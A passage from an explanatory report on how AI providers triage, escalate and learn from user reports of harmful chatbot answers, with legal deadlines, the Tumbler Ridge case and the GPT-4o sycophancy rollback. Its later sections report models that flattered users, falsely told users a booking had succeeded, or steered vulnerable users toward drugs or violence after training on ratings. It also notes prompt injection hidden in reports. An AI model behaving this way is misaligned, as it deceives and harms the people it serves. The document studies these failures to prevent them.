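Before any other sorting, software should pick out reports in which the user says that someone has been hurt or is in danger, and send them straight to a person. The rest can go through five steps:

1. Deduplicate. Software groups reports about the same conversation, then reports about different conversations that seem to describe the same fault.
2. Reproduce. A reviewer puts the same question to the same model version, with the same settings and earlier messages, several times.
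3. Rate severity. The reviewer judges how bad the harm would be if someone acted on the answer.
4. Set priority. The reviewer decides how soon somebody must deal with the case.
5. Sample the rejects. A second person rereads some of the reports that software or reviewers dismissed.

Grouping similar reports saves a lot of reading, but it can hide important details. If 200 people report the descaler advice and the 140th adds that her father is in hospital, her message may go unread once software has grouped it with the others. Reviewers should see any report in a group that mentions an injury, a different model version or a new language.

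Reproducing a reported answer can take many attempts because a model's replies to the same prompt vary. If a model gives a piece of dangerous advice 5% of the time, ten attempts have only a 40% chance of producing it (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40), and a reviewer would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance. "Could not reproduce" therefore means little unless the record includes the number of attempts, and the original conversation is often better evidence than a retest. When a report concerns an agent that deleted someone's files, staff should read the agent's logs and repeat the task only on a copy of the files.

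Severity and priority can differ a lot. Suppose one report describes instructions for making a poison, which the provider blocked last week, and another describes a wrong dose of children's paracetamol, which the model is still giving to everyone who asks. The poison instructions may be more severe, but the wrong dose is more urgent. Priority should also depend on how likely a report is to be true. A report of serious help with a weapon should be checked before a confirmed case of rudeness, even if the weapon report has only a one in ten chance of being true.

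Reviewers should be able to escalate difficult cases. According to X's *DSA Transparency Report*, its reviewers check a reported post first against the company's own rules and then against local law. They pass unclear cases to specialists and finally to the company's lawyers. After a case goes to the lawyers, X tells the other reviewers about the decision so that they can handle similar cases the same way.

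### Filtering for rare severe reports

A large provider can't have people read every report, so it will probably use a filter to choose which ones they see first. Suppose 20 of 100,000 reports are severe, and the filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would flag 18 severe reports and about 2,000 others, so its precision, the share of flagged reports that are severe, would be about 0.9%. Reading all 2,018 at five minutes each would take about 168 hours, or a little over four weeks for one person working full time.

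That is much less than the 8,333 hours it would take to read all 100,000 reports. But reviewers will open about 111 false alarms for every severe report, and after a morning of false alarms they may start dismissing reports too quickly. Police who run counter-terrorism tip lines also have to find rare cases among many tips.

The provider can trade missed cases against reading time:

| Severe reports caught | Others wrongly flagged | Severe reports passed | False alarms | Precision | Hours |
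| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | No filter | 20 | 99,980 | 0.02% | 8,333 |
| 90% | 2% | 18 | about 2,000 | 0.9% | 168 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 18 | about 500 | 3.5% | 43 |
| 99% | 10% | about 20 | about 10,000 | 0.2% | 835 |

Going from the second row to the last, the provider finds about two more severe reports but spends 667 more hours reading. That time is well worth spending if the reports concern a planned attack, but the provider could use it better elsewhere if they concern rude jokes.

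Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is almost useless for judging such a filter. A filter that rejected every report would be right 99.98% of the time and catch nothing. Platforms' published figures for their own moderation software show the same problem. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube reported an accuracy of about 99% for its software on user content but a recall (the share of the targeted content that the software catches) of 0.15%. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100% after rounding, with a recall of 52%.

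When severe reports are rare, a random sample of rejected reports is unlikely to include any. The 90% filter dismisses about 98,000 reports, two of them severe. A random sample of 1,000 would take 83 hours to read and have only about a 2% chance of including either one, so finding none would be no reason to trust the filter. The provider can learn more by adding realistic test reports to the queue and checking how many the filter passes, and by reading extra reports that the filter only just rejected. Random sampling is still useful for finding common mistakes, such as a filter that dismisses complaints written in slang.

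### Language models as triage tools

A language model could do much of the early sorting. It can translate a report, summarise a long conversation, suggest a category and group complaints that describe the same fault in different words. Translation alone would help, because platforms struggle to find reviewers for smaller languages. Facebook and Instagram together have 2,961 moderators who speak Spanish and one who speaks Maltese, according to the Danish study.

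The 87% agreement that Li and colleagues achieved is encouraging for sorting everyday complaints into seven broad categories, but it is poor evidence that a model could find 20 severe reports among 100,000. Their test had only 200 entries, few of which can have been about anything severe.

If the model that gave the descaler advice also triages the report, it may rate the advice safe for the same reason it gave it. A different model might catch the mistake, though models trained on similar text can share the same gaps. A reporter could also hide an instruction in the report, such as an order to mark the case urgent, and a reported jailbreak is text that has already made a model misbehave. The provider should treat the contents of a report only as material to classify, and give the sorting model no power to close cases or contact anyone.

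A sensible arrangement lets the model move a report up the queue but not discard it. Many reports will stay at the bottom, where people may never read them, so a provider should publish the share of reports that nobody has read.

### Reporter reputation

Staff can also sort reports by who sent them. Bugcrowd, the platform that handled reports at DEF CON, tracks the quality of its users' earlier submissions, and its commercial clients can use that record to filter new ones. McGregor and colleagues think such a system would have saved their panel a lot of work. In several submissions, spot checks of the data contradicted the participant's claims, and McGregor and colleagues would have blocked those participants in a commercial setting. Trusted flagger status formalizes the same idea, but an authority grants it in advance.

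Reporter reputation works best for people who report often. Most chatbot users will probably report only once or twice, so they have little or no record to judge. The most serious report may still come from one of them, perhaps a mother who has just read her son's conversations. Anonymous reporters can't build up a record, and a patient abuser can earn a good one with easy, accurate reports before sending false ones. Even an honest record may not carry over to other subjects. A security researcher who has reported 50 valid jailbreaks may be no better than anyone else at judging advice about a heart condition.

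The person who sent IWF 8,300 false reports could have come across real abuse the next day. A provider can limit how much of the queue such a reporter takes up, for instance by having staff read a few of their reports each week and grouping the rest. Reputation is a fair way to decide which of two similar reports to read first, but it shouldn't determine how severe a report is rated or keep staff from reading a report that someone is in danger.

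## Acting on a severe report

Once triage has prioritized a severe report, the provider has to find out what happened, keep it from happening again and decide who outside the company needs to know. Suppose a woman in Ghent reports through a provider's public web form that her father has died. He had asked the provider's chatbot how to clean his shower, followed its advice to mix bleach with an acidic descaler, and died from the gas. She has his tablet, and the conversation is still on it.

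### From the report to a reply

The provider should first protect the relevant records from deletion. The father's conversation may be due for automatic deletion, or his daughter may close his account without realising that this could erase the conversation. Whoever opens the report should preserve the conversation, any other reports about the same advice, and the record of the model version, filters and instructions in use at the time. They should also record when the report arrived and when someone first read it, because legal deadlines may depend on those times.

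Staff next confirm which model was involved. The father may have used three chatbots, or an app that a deployer built on the provider's model. Staff can identify the model from the provider's log if they can find the conversation. A screenshot is weaker evidence because anyone can edit one. If he ran a downloaded model on his own computer, the provider may never be certain.

Staff should not wait for certainty before containing the problem. They may be able to add a filter within hours that blocks advice to mix the two chemicals, though it would also block some harmless answers about cleaning. Going back to an earlier version of the model affects every user and may bring back old faults. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) requires signatories to take stronger measures if they no longer judge a model's systemic risks acceptable, which can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling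 the model. After any fix, a reviewer should ask the father's question again many times, in different wordings and languages.

A person should reply to the daughter on the day somebody reads her report. Whoever replies can give her a case number, ask her to keep the tablet and the conversation, and tell her when she will hear more. The provider doesn't need to establish the cause before writing to her, and it shouldn't suggest one it hasn't checked.

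Support staff can do much of this work, but some decisions need a person with more authority:

- keeping or reading a conversation that the company's privacy rules would normally protect;
- restricting a feature or withdrawing a model;
- telling a regulator that the model was probably involved;
- giving a user's identity and messages to the police;
- reopening the model's risk assessment.

Measure 8.1 of the Code describes one arrangement that signatories can use. Executives in charge of research or products are also responsible for systemic risks and manage the response to serious incidents, while at least one executive without such responsibilities supports and monitors that work. This separation is useful because a head of product who would have to withdraw a model has an incentive to judge the evidence weak. Support agents also need to know which executive to phone outside working hours,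 and whom to try next if there is no answer.

### Deadlines for telling the authorities

The AI Office's Code has four deadlines for an initial report on a serious incident, and the California Legislature's SB 53 has two:

| Rule | What happened | Deadline | Counted from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Awareness of the model's involvement |
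| Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Awareness of the model's involvement |
| Code | Death | 10 days | Awareness of the model's involvement |
| Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of EU fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | Awareness of the model's involvement |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Discovery of the incident |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Discovery of the risk |

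Under the Code, a provider may read about a death in the newspapers weeks before its deadline begins, if it has no reason to connect the death with its model. Under SB 53, time runs from when the provider discovers the incident itself. The provider makes the 24-hour disclosure to whichever authority is appropriate for the danger, such as the police, and sends ordinary reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The father's death would trigger neither Californian deadline, because it doesn't meet the law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

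New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Before then, providers covered by the Act should check the final text for its reporting deadline, which may differ from California's.

Signatories can file the Code's initial report before they finish investigating. They give the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, their response and any action they recommend to the authorities. They can also say what they don't yet know. The analysis of the root cause and any related patterns can follow in later reports, which are due at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved. The final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. SB 53 allows but doesn't require developers to amend a report when they learn more.

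### When a provider becomes "aware"

Suppose the provider's software files the daughter's report under "incorrect information", and nobody opens it for eight days. The Code's glossary doesn't define "aware", and SB 53 doesn't define "discovering", so neither text settles whether the reporting deadline has been running during that time.

On one reading, a provider becomes "aware" of a problem only when an employee reads the report, so the deadline runs from then. This fits the ordinary meaning of the word, but it would let a provider postpone its deadlines by employing too few reviewers. On the opposite reading, the provider becomes aware when the report arrives, because it invited the public to send such reports. This removes the incentive to read slowly, but it may be too harsh on a provider that has just received 100,000 reports, most of them about trivial mistakes.

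The Code's wording gives some support to a strict view. Signatories must report if they "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that their model caused the harm, so they can't wait for proof. They also commit to reporting "without undue delay" and to giving the process enough resources, which a provider with weeks of unread reports would find hard to demonstrate. But the separate rule on vulnerability disclosure counts from the date a signatory "is made aware" of an evaluator's findings, which sounds more like receiving them than "become aware", the phrase used for incidents, does. The difference is small, and a court might give it no weight.

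A misfiled report is worse for the provider if an employee read it and chose the wrong category, because that employee had seen the facts. The provider would also struggle to claim ignorance if its software correctly labelled the report as a death but sent it to a queue nobody checked. Unless the AI Office has told it otherwise, a provider is safest counting its deadline from the day the report arrived.

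### A dated example

The table below follows the Ghent report under the Code, with invented dates.

| Date in 2027 | Event or deadline |
| --- | --- |
| 27 February | The father dies. |
| 1 March | His daughter's report arrives, and software misfiles it. |
| 9 March | A reviewer rereading dismissed reports finds it, freezes the conversation and phones the executive on duty. Staff add a filter and write to the daughter. |
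| 11 March | The initial report is due, if the provider became aware on arrival. |
| 12 March | Repeated tests confirm that the model version gives the advice. |
| 19 March | The initial report is due, if awareness began when the reviewer read the daughter's report. |
| 22 March | The initial report is due, if awareness began with the confirmed tests. This is the riskiest reading, since the provider already had good reason to suspect its model on 9 March. |
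| 8 April | An intermediate report is due, if the provider filed the first one on 11 March. |
| 20 April | A corrected model passes its tests, and the provider treats the incident as resolved. |
| 19 June | The final report is due. |

The provider that counts the deadline from the arrival of the user's report has only two days left when the reviewer finds it. That should be enough time to file an initial report with some gaps marked "not yet known", if somebody has already prepared the form and knows where to send it. The provider must then keep its documentation for at least five years.

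The deadline can also change while a case is open. If the father were in hospital on 1 March, the provider might think it had 15 days, until 16 March. If he then died on 14 March, the 10-day deadline for a death, counted literally from 1 March, would already have passed. When someone's life is in danger, the provider should work to the shorter deadline from the start.

### Referral to the police and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

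These deadlines don't cover a user who seems dangerous but hasn't hurt anyone. The Code's deadlines apply after harm has occurred, and California's 24-hour deadline applies only to a critical safety incident. A provider's own policy may therefore largely determine whether it tells the police about a user who describes shooting people, as OpenAI's did before a mass shooting in Canada.

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and brother at home, then six people at a secondary school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. It had found the account through "automated tools and human investigations", not a user report, according to its statement in CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*.

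Before the Tumbler Ridge attack, an automated system flagged the shooter's descriptions of gun violence, and about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to call the police, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. Some wanted to notify the Canadian authorities, but company leaders decided against it, Israel National News reported. *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) reports that OpenAI's threshold for contacting police was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and that the company said it had found no credible or imminent planning. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack.

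Soon after the ban, she moved to a second ChatGPT account, according to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), whose reporter reviewed material from her chat history. Between June 2025 and the attack, she used ChatGPT to discuss firearms, explosives, suicide and mass shootings. OpenAI said it discovered the second account only after the police had identified her. There may have been more, since the law clinic CIPPIC refers to "various accounts". The ban had closed one account, but nobody outside OpenAI had been warned about her.

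#### What changed afterwards

In a letter to Canadian ministers later that month, OpenAI said it had loosened its threshold "several months ago". It said a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred to police, and that it would now refer the account it had banned in June. Global News, which quoted the letter in *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*, asked exactly when the threshold had changed but had received no answer by publication.

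The date of the change matters because if OpenAI loosened the threshold before the attack, it could have applied the new one to accounts it had already banned. Canada later asked OpenAI to review previously flagged cases, according to CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026). Any provider that changes its threshold should recheck recent borderline cases, even if no government asks it to.

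OpenAI also said mental health and behavioural professionals now help review difficult cases. It promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Canada's AI minister replied that he had not seen a detailed plan for carrying out these commitments (BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*). DW reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town for the company's failure to alert the police, and that the province's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

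British Columbia has since sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the company failed to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). In November 2026, the province's departing attorney general urged the incoming government to continue the lawsuit and keep pressing for changes to Canada's Criminal Code (CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026)).

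OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). The figure doesn't show how many cases staff considered or how many referrals concerned a real danger. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and then one every six months (TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori*).

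An OpenAI official told a British public inquiry that experts in the company's legal team make the judgement calls on referrals, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*. HeadTopics is a news aggregator, and its account gives the wrong month for the shooting, so the official's statement needs confirmation.

#### The case for earlier referral and the case against

The best argument for earlier referral is that the police may know things the provider doesn't. Castanet reported that officers had already visited the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns. Her messages might have looked like fantasy to OpenAI's staff but more worrying to someone who knew about those visits. Requiring a threat to be imminent also misses people who have serious plans but don't tell a chatbot the date. Even so, nobody can know whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented an attack eight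 months later, particularly as the police already knew of her.

Part of the argument against referring more users to the police is that more of them will be harmless. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, told CityNews that any such system will have false positives, such as parents caught by automatic reporting of child abuse images after photographing their own child in the bath. Suppose reviewers consider 10,000 accounts in a year that describe violence, and five of those users will attack someone. Under a strict threshold, reviewers refer 100 accounts, including one of the five attackers. Under a looser one, they refer 2,000, including four. The looser threshold gives the police a chance to stop three more attacks, but it also means referring 1,897 more people who would never have attacked anyone.

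The harm from those extra referrals depends on what the police do with them. A search of existing records may do the user little harm, but sending armed officers to a frightened teenager's home could be disastrous. Even when a referral leads to no action, the police see messages that the user may have thought were private. Leyton-Brown told CityNews that one question to settle is how much privacy people should expect. A lower threshold could also make people with violent thoughts less willing to discuss them with a chatbot that might direct them to help. Some users might also stop reporting harmful answers, since a report can draw attention to their own messages.

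On balance, a provider probably shouldn't require a credible threat of serious violence to be imminent before referring the user, because it can't see enough of the user's life to judge timing. Credibility should remain a requirement, and someone trained in threat assessment should judge it. A report from a relative can help, since she may know that the user owns a gun or has threatened a teacher. When the provider refers a case, it should send only the relevant messages and explain what it doesn't know. If it decides not to refer, it should record why, note any staff who disagreed, and set a date to review the case.

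### When a report should reopen the risk assessment

Before a signatory places a model on the market, it sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the systemic risks are acceptable. Under Measure 7.6 of the AI Office's Code, the signatory must update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification "has been materially undermined". Possible grounds include a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one, so a user report about a competitor's product may be grounds for an update.

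The amount of harm in a report is a poor guide to whether the provider should reopen the assessment. The death in Ghent is a serious incident, but one piece of bad cleaning advice may be weak evidence about the large-scale risks that the Model Report covers. Another user might report getting workable instructions for a nerve agent despite the model's safeguards, with nobody hurt. If the provider had justified the model's release by arguing that its safeguards would block such requests, this second report would be a direct reason to doubt that argument. The cleaning advice would also become relevant if the investigation found that an update had weakened the model's safeguards on chemicals generally.

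Signatories must also list in the Model Report the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. They can write some of these conditions so that the people who read user reports can recognise them. For example, a provider could commit to reopening the assessment if staff confirm one report of a jailbreak that gives detailed help with a biological weapon, or if three unrelated users report that an agent ignored an instruction to stop. A reviewer could then escalate a matching report without having to judge the whole risk assessment.

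An update should follow "within a reasonable amount of time" after the signatory becomes aware of the grounds for it. This sets no fixed number of days, and it is again unclear whether a signatory counts as aware of a report that nobody has read. For its most capable models, a signatory must generally send an updated Model Report at least every six months anyway. It can then consider together any near misses that were individually too minor to reopen the assessment, if it has kept a record of them.

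## Finding patterns across many reports

Occasionally a single report is enough to act on, such as one showing that a model gave workable instructions for a nerve agent. But most reports describe one bad answer from a model that may answer the same question differently next time, and a provider with hundreds of millions of conversations has to expect some bad answers. From one complaint about a wrong dose of paracetamol, staff can't tell how many other people have received the same advice or whether last week's update caused it. Asking the model the question again, as a reviewer does in triage, measures only how often it fails on that question.

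Some faults, such as lower salary suggestions for women, can't appear in a single report at all, only in a comparison across many users.

### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose a structure for learning from many reports together in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*. The evaluated system is the one that reports are about, such as ChatGPT or a bank's loan algorithm. The affected population is everyone who may report on that system, which for ChatGPT could include users' families. The administrator, who collects the reports, can be the provider, an organisation that uses the system (such as a hospital with an AI note-taker), or an outsider such as a government body or a campaign group.

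The administrator combines reports as they arrive, and certain results trigger action. In the ChatGPT example, which the researchers call speculative, users send transcripts and notes. If these show dangerous behaviour on a wide scale, OpenAI restores the previous model and examines why its own tests failed. A real provider would need a more exact condition than "wide scale", because a team under pressure to keep a new model online could always argue that the problem wasn't widespread enough yet. For example, the provider could commit to pausing an update if confirmed reports of the model encouraging self-harm exceed a stated number per million conversations.

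Two American databases show what can be learned by analysing reports together. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau uses its database mainly to settle complaints. It passes each complaint about a bank to that bank and requires a response, but according to Dai and colleagues it doesn't analyse the complaints itself. Academics who did so found problematic trends. Officials use the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) mainly as a source of evidence. They look for side effects that people report more often than expected, and have discovered several that way.

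Who runs a reporting system greatly affects what comes of the reports. A provider knows when it changed the model and can change it back, but it can also ignore an unwelcome result or keep it private. An outsider can pressure the provider through legal action or the press but has almost no information beyond the reports. When the Mozilla Foundation collected reports of regretted YouTube recommendations through a browser extension in 2020 and 2021, it found that non-English speakers fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm. Outside projects also tend to depend on grants, and some have closed. As of June 2025, Dai and colleagues knew of no public mechanism of the kind they described in mainstream use for an AI system.

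### A rise in reports after an update

Suppose a provider normally receives 4 reports of dangerous medical advice per million conversations. On the day after an update, 5 million conversations bring 38 such reports, where the provider would expect 5 × 4 = 20. If reports arrive independently at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of getting at least 38 by chance is

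P(X ≥ 38) = Σ e⁻²⁰ 20ᵏ / k!, summed over k = 38, 39, 40 and so on, ≈ 0.0002

If the normal rate is 4 reports per million conversations, the chance of getting at least 38 reports in 5 million conversations is about 1 in 4,600. This seems strong evidence that something has changed, but it assumes that the reports are independent, so staff must link duplicates before counting. It also assumes that the normal rate really is 4 per million. If the provider estimated that rate from only one earlier day, with 20 reports in 5 million conversations, that day might have been unusually quiet. If the underlying rate was the same on both days, the chance that at least 38 of the 58 reports would come from the later day is about 1%, which is much weaker evidence.

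A second difficulty is that providers watch many categories at once, so false alarms add up. A provider that checks 50 categories every day makes 18,250 checks a year. If each check has a one in 4,600 chance of a false alarm, the provider should expect about four false alarms a year, or about 40 if it also divides every category into ten languages. With a looser threshold of one in 100 and no division by language, it should expect about 180. Checking a running total every day and stopping at the first striking figure causes a similar problem, because each check adds to the probability that a striking figure will appear by chance.

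A sequential test allows for repeated checking. In a simple version, the provider gives each category a score of 1 when it releases an update, and the score then measures how much better the reports fit a doubled rate than the normal one. Each report multiplies the score by 2. To allow for the traffic, the provider divides the score by e (about 2.718) for every report it would normally expect:

score = 2ⁿ / eᴱ, where n is the number of reports so far and E is the expected number

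After the first day, the score is 2³⁸ / e²⁰, or about 567. With an ordinary 20 reports, it would have been about 0.002. If nothing has changed, the score's average value stays at 1, and by a theorem about such scores, the chance that it *ever* reaches 1,000 is at most one in 1,000. With 50 categories, the chance that any category's score ever reaches 1,000 by luck is therefore at most 50 in 1,000, or 5%, no matter how often staff look.

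The 38 reports do not quite trigger this alarm. If 32 more arrive the next day, the total is 70 against an expected 40, the score passes 5,000, and the alarm goes off. The alarm comes a day later, but the provider gets far fewer false alarms. If it restarts the score at each of 12 updates a year, it should expect no more than one false alarm about every 20 months. It must restart the score because a month of normal traffic brings it so close to zero that a new fault would take a long time to raise it.

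If the harm is severe, the provider shouldn't wait for the second day. Reading all 38 reports at five minutes each takes just over three hours, and a reviewer may recognise the same mistake in most of them. The test is more useful for deciding which of 50 categories to review this way. It only works for categories that already exist. Grouping free-text complaints with software can suggest new ones, but the provider should test a new category on later reports, because the reports that suggested it were bound to look like a cluster.

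### When people report more readily

This arithmetic can't distinguish a more harmful model from users who are more willing to report. If a newspaper published an article about bad medical advice from chatbots on the morning of the update, and the article doubled the share of harmful answers that users report, the provider should expect 40 reports from an unchanged model. The article could therefore explain the whole rise to 38.

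The best remedy is to release the update first to a random half of users, so that press coverage can reach both groups. If each version has 2.5 million conversations, an article that doubled reporting would bring about 20 reports from each, while a fault that doubled the harm would bring about 20 from the new version and 10 from the old. Counts this small could mislead on a single day, so the provider would need to run the comparison for several days. If everyone already has the update, reviewers can judge random conversations from before and after it, though a harm this rare would require an enormous sample or a good filter.

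### Which groups a system harms most

Similar reasoning can find a group that a system harms more than others. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) compare a group's share of reports with its share of users. The administrator needs to know the group's share of users, then picks a factor, β, and tests whether the group's share of reports is more than β times that share.

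Their preferred version works like a bet that the group is overrepresented. A report from the group raises the group's score, and a report from anyone else lowers it. The administrator divides the permitted chance of a false alarm among the groups, much as in the example above, so the chance of ever wrongly flagging any group stays below a chosen limit.

A group can be overrepresented in reports without being harmed more than average, because some people complain more readily. Dai and colleagues therefore ask the administrator to assume that the group's ratio of reports to harm is at most b times the average. If the test establishes that the group's share of reports is at least β times its share of traffic, its true risk is at least β / b times the average. Suppose Portuguese conversations make up 5% of a chatbot's traffic, and the test establishes that they produce at least 12% of the reports,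 or 2.4 times their share. If Portuguese speakers are at most twice as inclined to report as the average user, their risk is at least 2.4 / 2 = 1.2 times the average. If they might be three times as inclined, the lower limit falls to 0.8, and the test no longer shows that their risk is above average. The administrator can't tell from the reports alone which assumption is right.

The researchers tried the method on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid-19 vaccination. They divided people by age and sex into 29 groups, set β at 2 and allowed a 10% chance of any false alarm. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, which VAERS had received by 23 March 2021. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 in May, when regulators first authorised a vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds. The researchers suggest the test might have identified the risk to young men sooner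 than studies did at the time. However, they knew in advance which side effect to look for, and had to estimate how many people in each group had been vaccinated.

A second trial used real American mortgage decisions from 2019 but simulated the reports, so the researchers could check whether the flagged groups had been treated worse. They looked for groups whose members were refused loans unusually often despite healthy finances. With β at 1.2 and 115 groups, the betting test needed about 400 to 640 reports on average, depending on who was assumed to complain. The groups it flagged first had about 1.7 times the average risk. With β at 1.8, it needed about 4,600 to 16,400 reports. In one case where people with poor finances complained most, the groups flagged by a faster, approximate test had an average risk only 5% above normal.

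For a chatbot, the method suits languages, countries and app versions, because the provider already has traffic figures for each. It is harder to use for race or disability, because most providers don't have this information about their users and many users would not want to enter it on a form.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, a few days after releasing it. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

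OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users can favour agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and hasn't published an experiment that removes only the ratings.

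Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard sets of questions, and a small group of users who tried it in an A/B test (some users get the new version and others keep the old one) seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company chose to rely on the good results over the testers' concerns and released the model, a decision it later described as wrong.

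The A/B test was a poor check for flattery. OpenAI's measures in such tests usually include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had also trained the updated model on those kinds of ratings. A model that had learned to flatter users into pressing thumbs-up would do well in both training and the test.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Over the next two days, OpenAI monitored early use and internal signals, "including user feedback", and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

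Users had meanwhile been posting examples on X and Reddit, including one in which the model endorsed flat-earth and conspiracy beliefs. Dai and colleagues argue that these posts were essential to exposing the fault. They see likes and reposts as a crude form of aggregation, which showed that many people had met the same behaviour and considered it a problem. OpenAI has not published how much weight it gave to public posts, ratings or its own monitoring, though it thanked "everyone who's spoken up about this" in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Ratings alone would probably have revealed the fault more slowly, because the test users had liked the model.

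Social media worked unusually well in this case because the fault affected nearly everyone, was easy to reproduce, and often produced funny results. Dai and colleagues compare the case with Reddit threads from about the same time, in which people described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions while using ChatGPT. Some of those delusions had begun weeks before the update. National magazines covered the stories, but by June 2025 OpenAI had published no similar explanation of them. The researchers acknowledge that this may be partly because delusions are harder to fix than a bad update. Still, a provider with a proper reporting channel should be able to notice a fault even if it isn't entertaining.

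OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or personality issues, as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, let interested users try models early, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction when it uses feedback.

### Ratings as a training target

The GPT-4o case exposed a conflict between two uses of the thumbs-down button. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, as OpenAI points out, so a provider can treat it as a warning. The provider can also train the model to get fewer of them. That training can make the warning less reliable, because the model may learn to avoid complaints without avoiding the harm that people complain about.

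In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model had to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. A provider that counted thumbs-downs in a product like this would have seen fewer of them, even though customers were left without tickets.

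In another task, the model acted as a therapist for people tempted by drugs, violence or theft. Even when only 2% of users rewarded it for encouraging them to give in, the model learned to recognise those users from hints in their background and encourage them, while still giving the others sensible advice. The model often did not score substantially worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Filtering the training conversations with another language model sometimes helped, but sometimes the model being trained learned subtler manipulation instead.

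These users were language models, and Williams and colleagues admit that some of the scenarios are unrealistic. The experiments are good evidence that training on ratings can produce such behaviour, but they don't show how often it happens in products.

Meta's experiments used real people. The researchers behind *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* built a model that predicted which answers would receive a heart, which users gave to about 0.1% of messages, and used its predictions as one of three rewards, alongside helpfulness and safety. They then compared three versions in live use, with at least a million prompts each:

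| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to end conversations pleasantly, sometimes before the user had finished. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. More seriously for safety, the model that predicted hearts sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals and was poor at telling true answers from false ones. Meta used a separate safety reward to counter the low scores for refusals, but safety scores still fell somewhat.

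*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes similar problems with thumbs-up ratings. Users often skipped the button when the model asked a useful clarifying question, then pressed it for the final answer, so the model used to predict ratings favoured long answers over questions. The developers did not train directly on these predictions and used them only as an additional score for ranking candidate answers.

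Many providers first train a preference model, which scores answers according to broader human judgements, rather than training directly on user ratings. Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied rated Claude conversations and found that users often liked distorting ones. They also tested a preference model on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite harmful deference. Choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed the share of harmful answers. That is better than the raw ratings might suggest, but the model did not reliably protect against harmful answers.

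The safest approach is probably to keep at least one measure of harm out of training. Reviewers can judge random conversations without seeing the ratings, and the provider can reserve those judgements for deciding whether an update is safe. It can still train on reports once a reviewer has confirmed the fault. If thumbs-up ratings jump suddenly after an update, somebody should also read the conversations that received them.

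### What outsiders need to check a provider's claims

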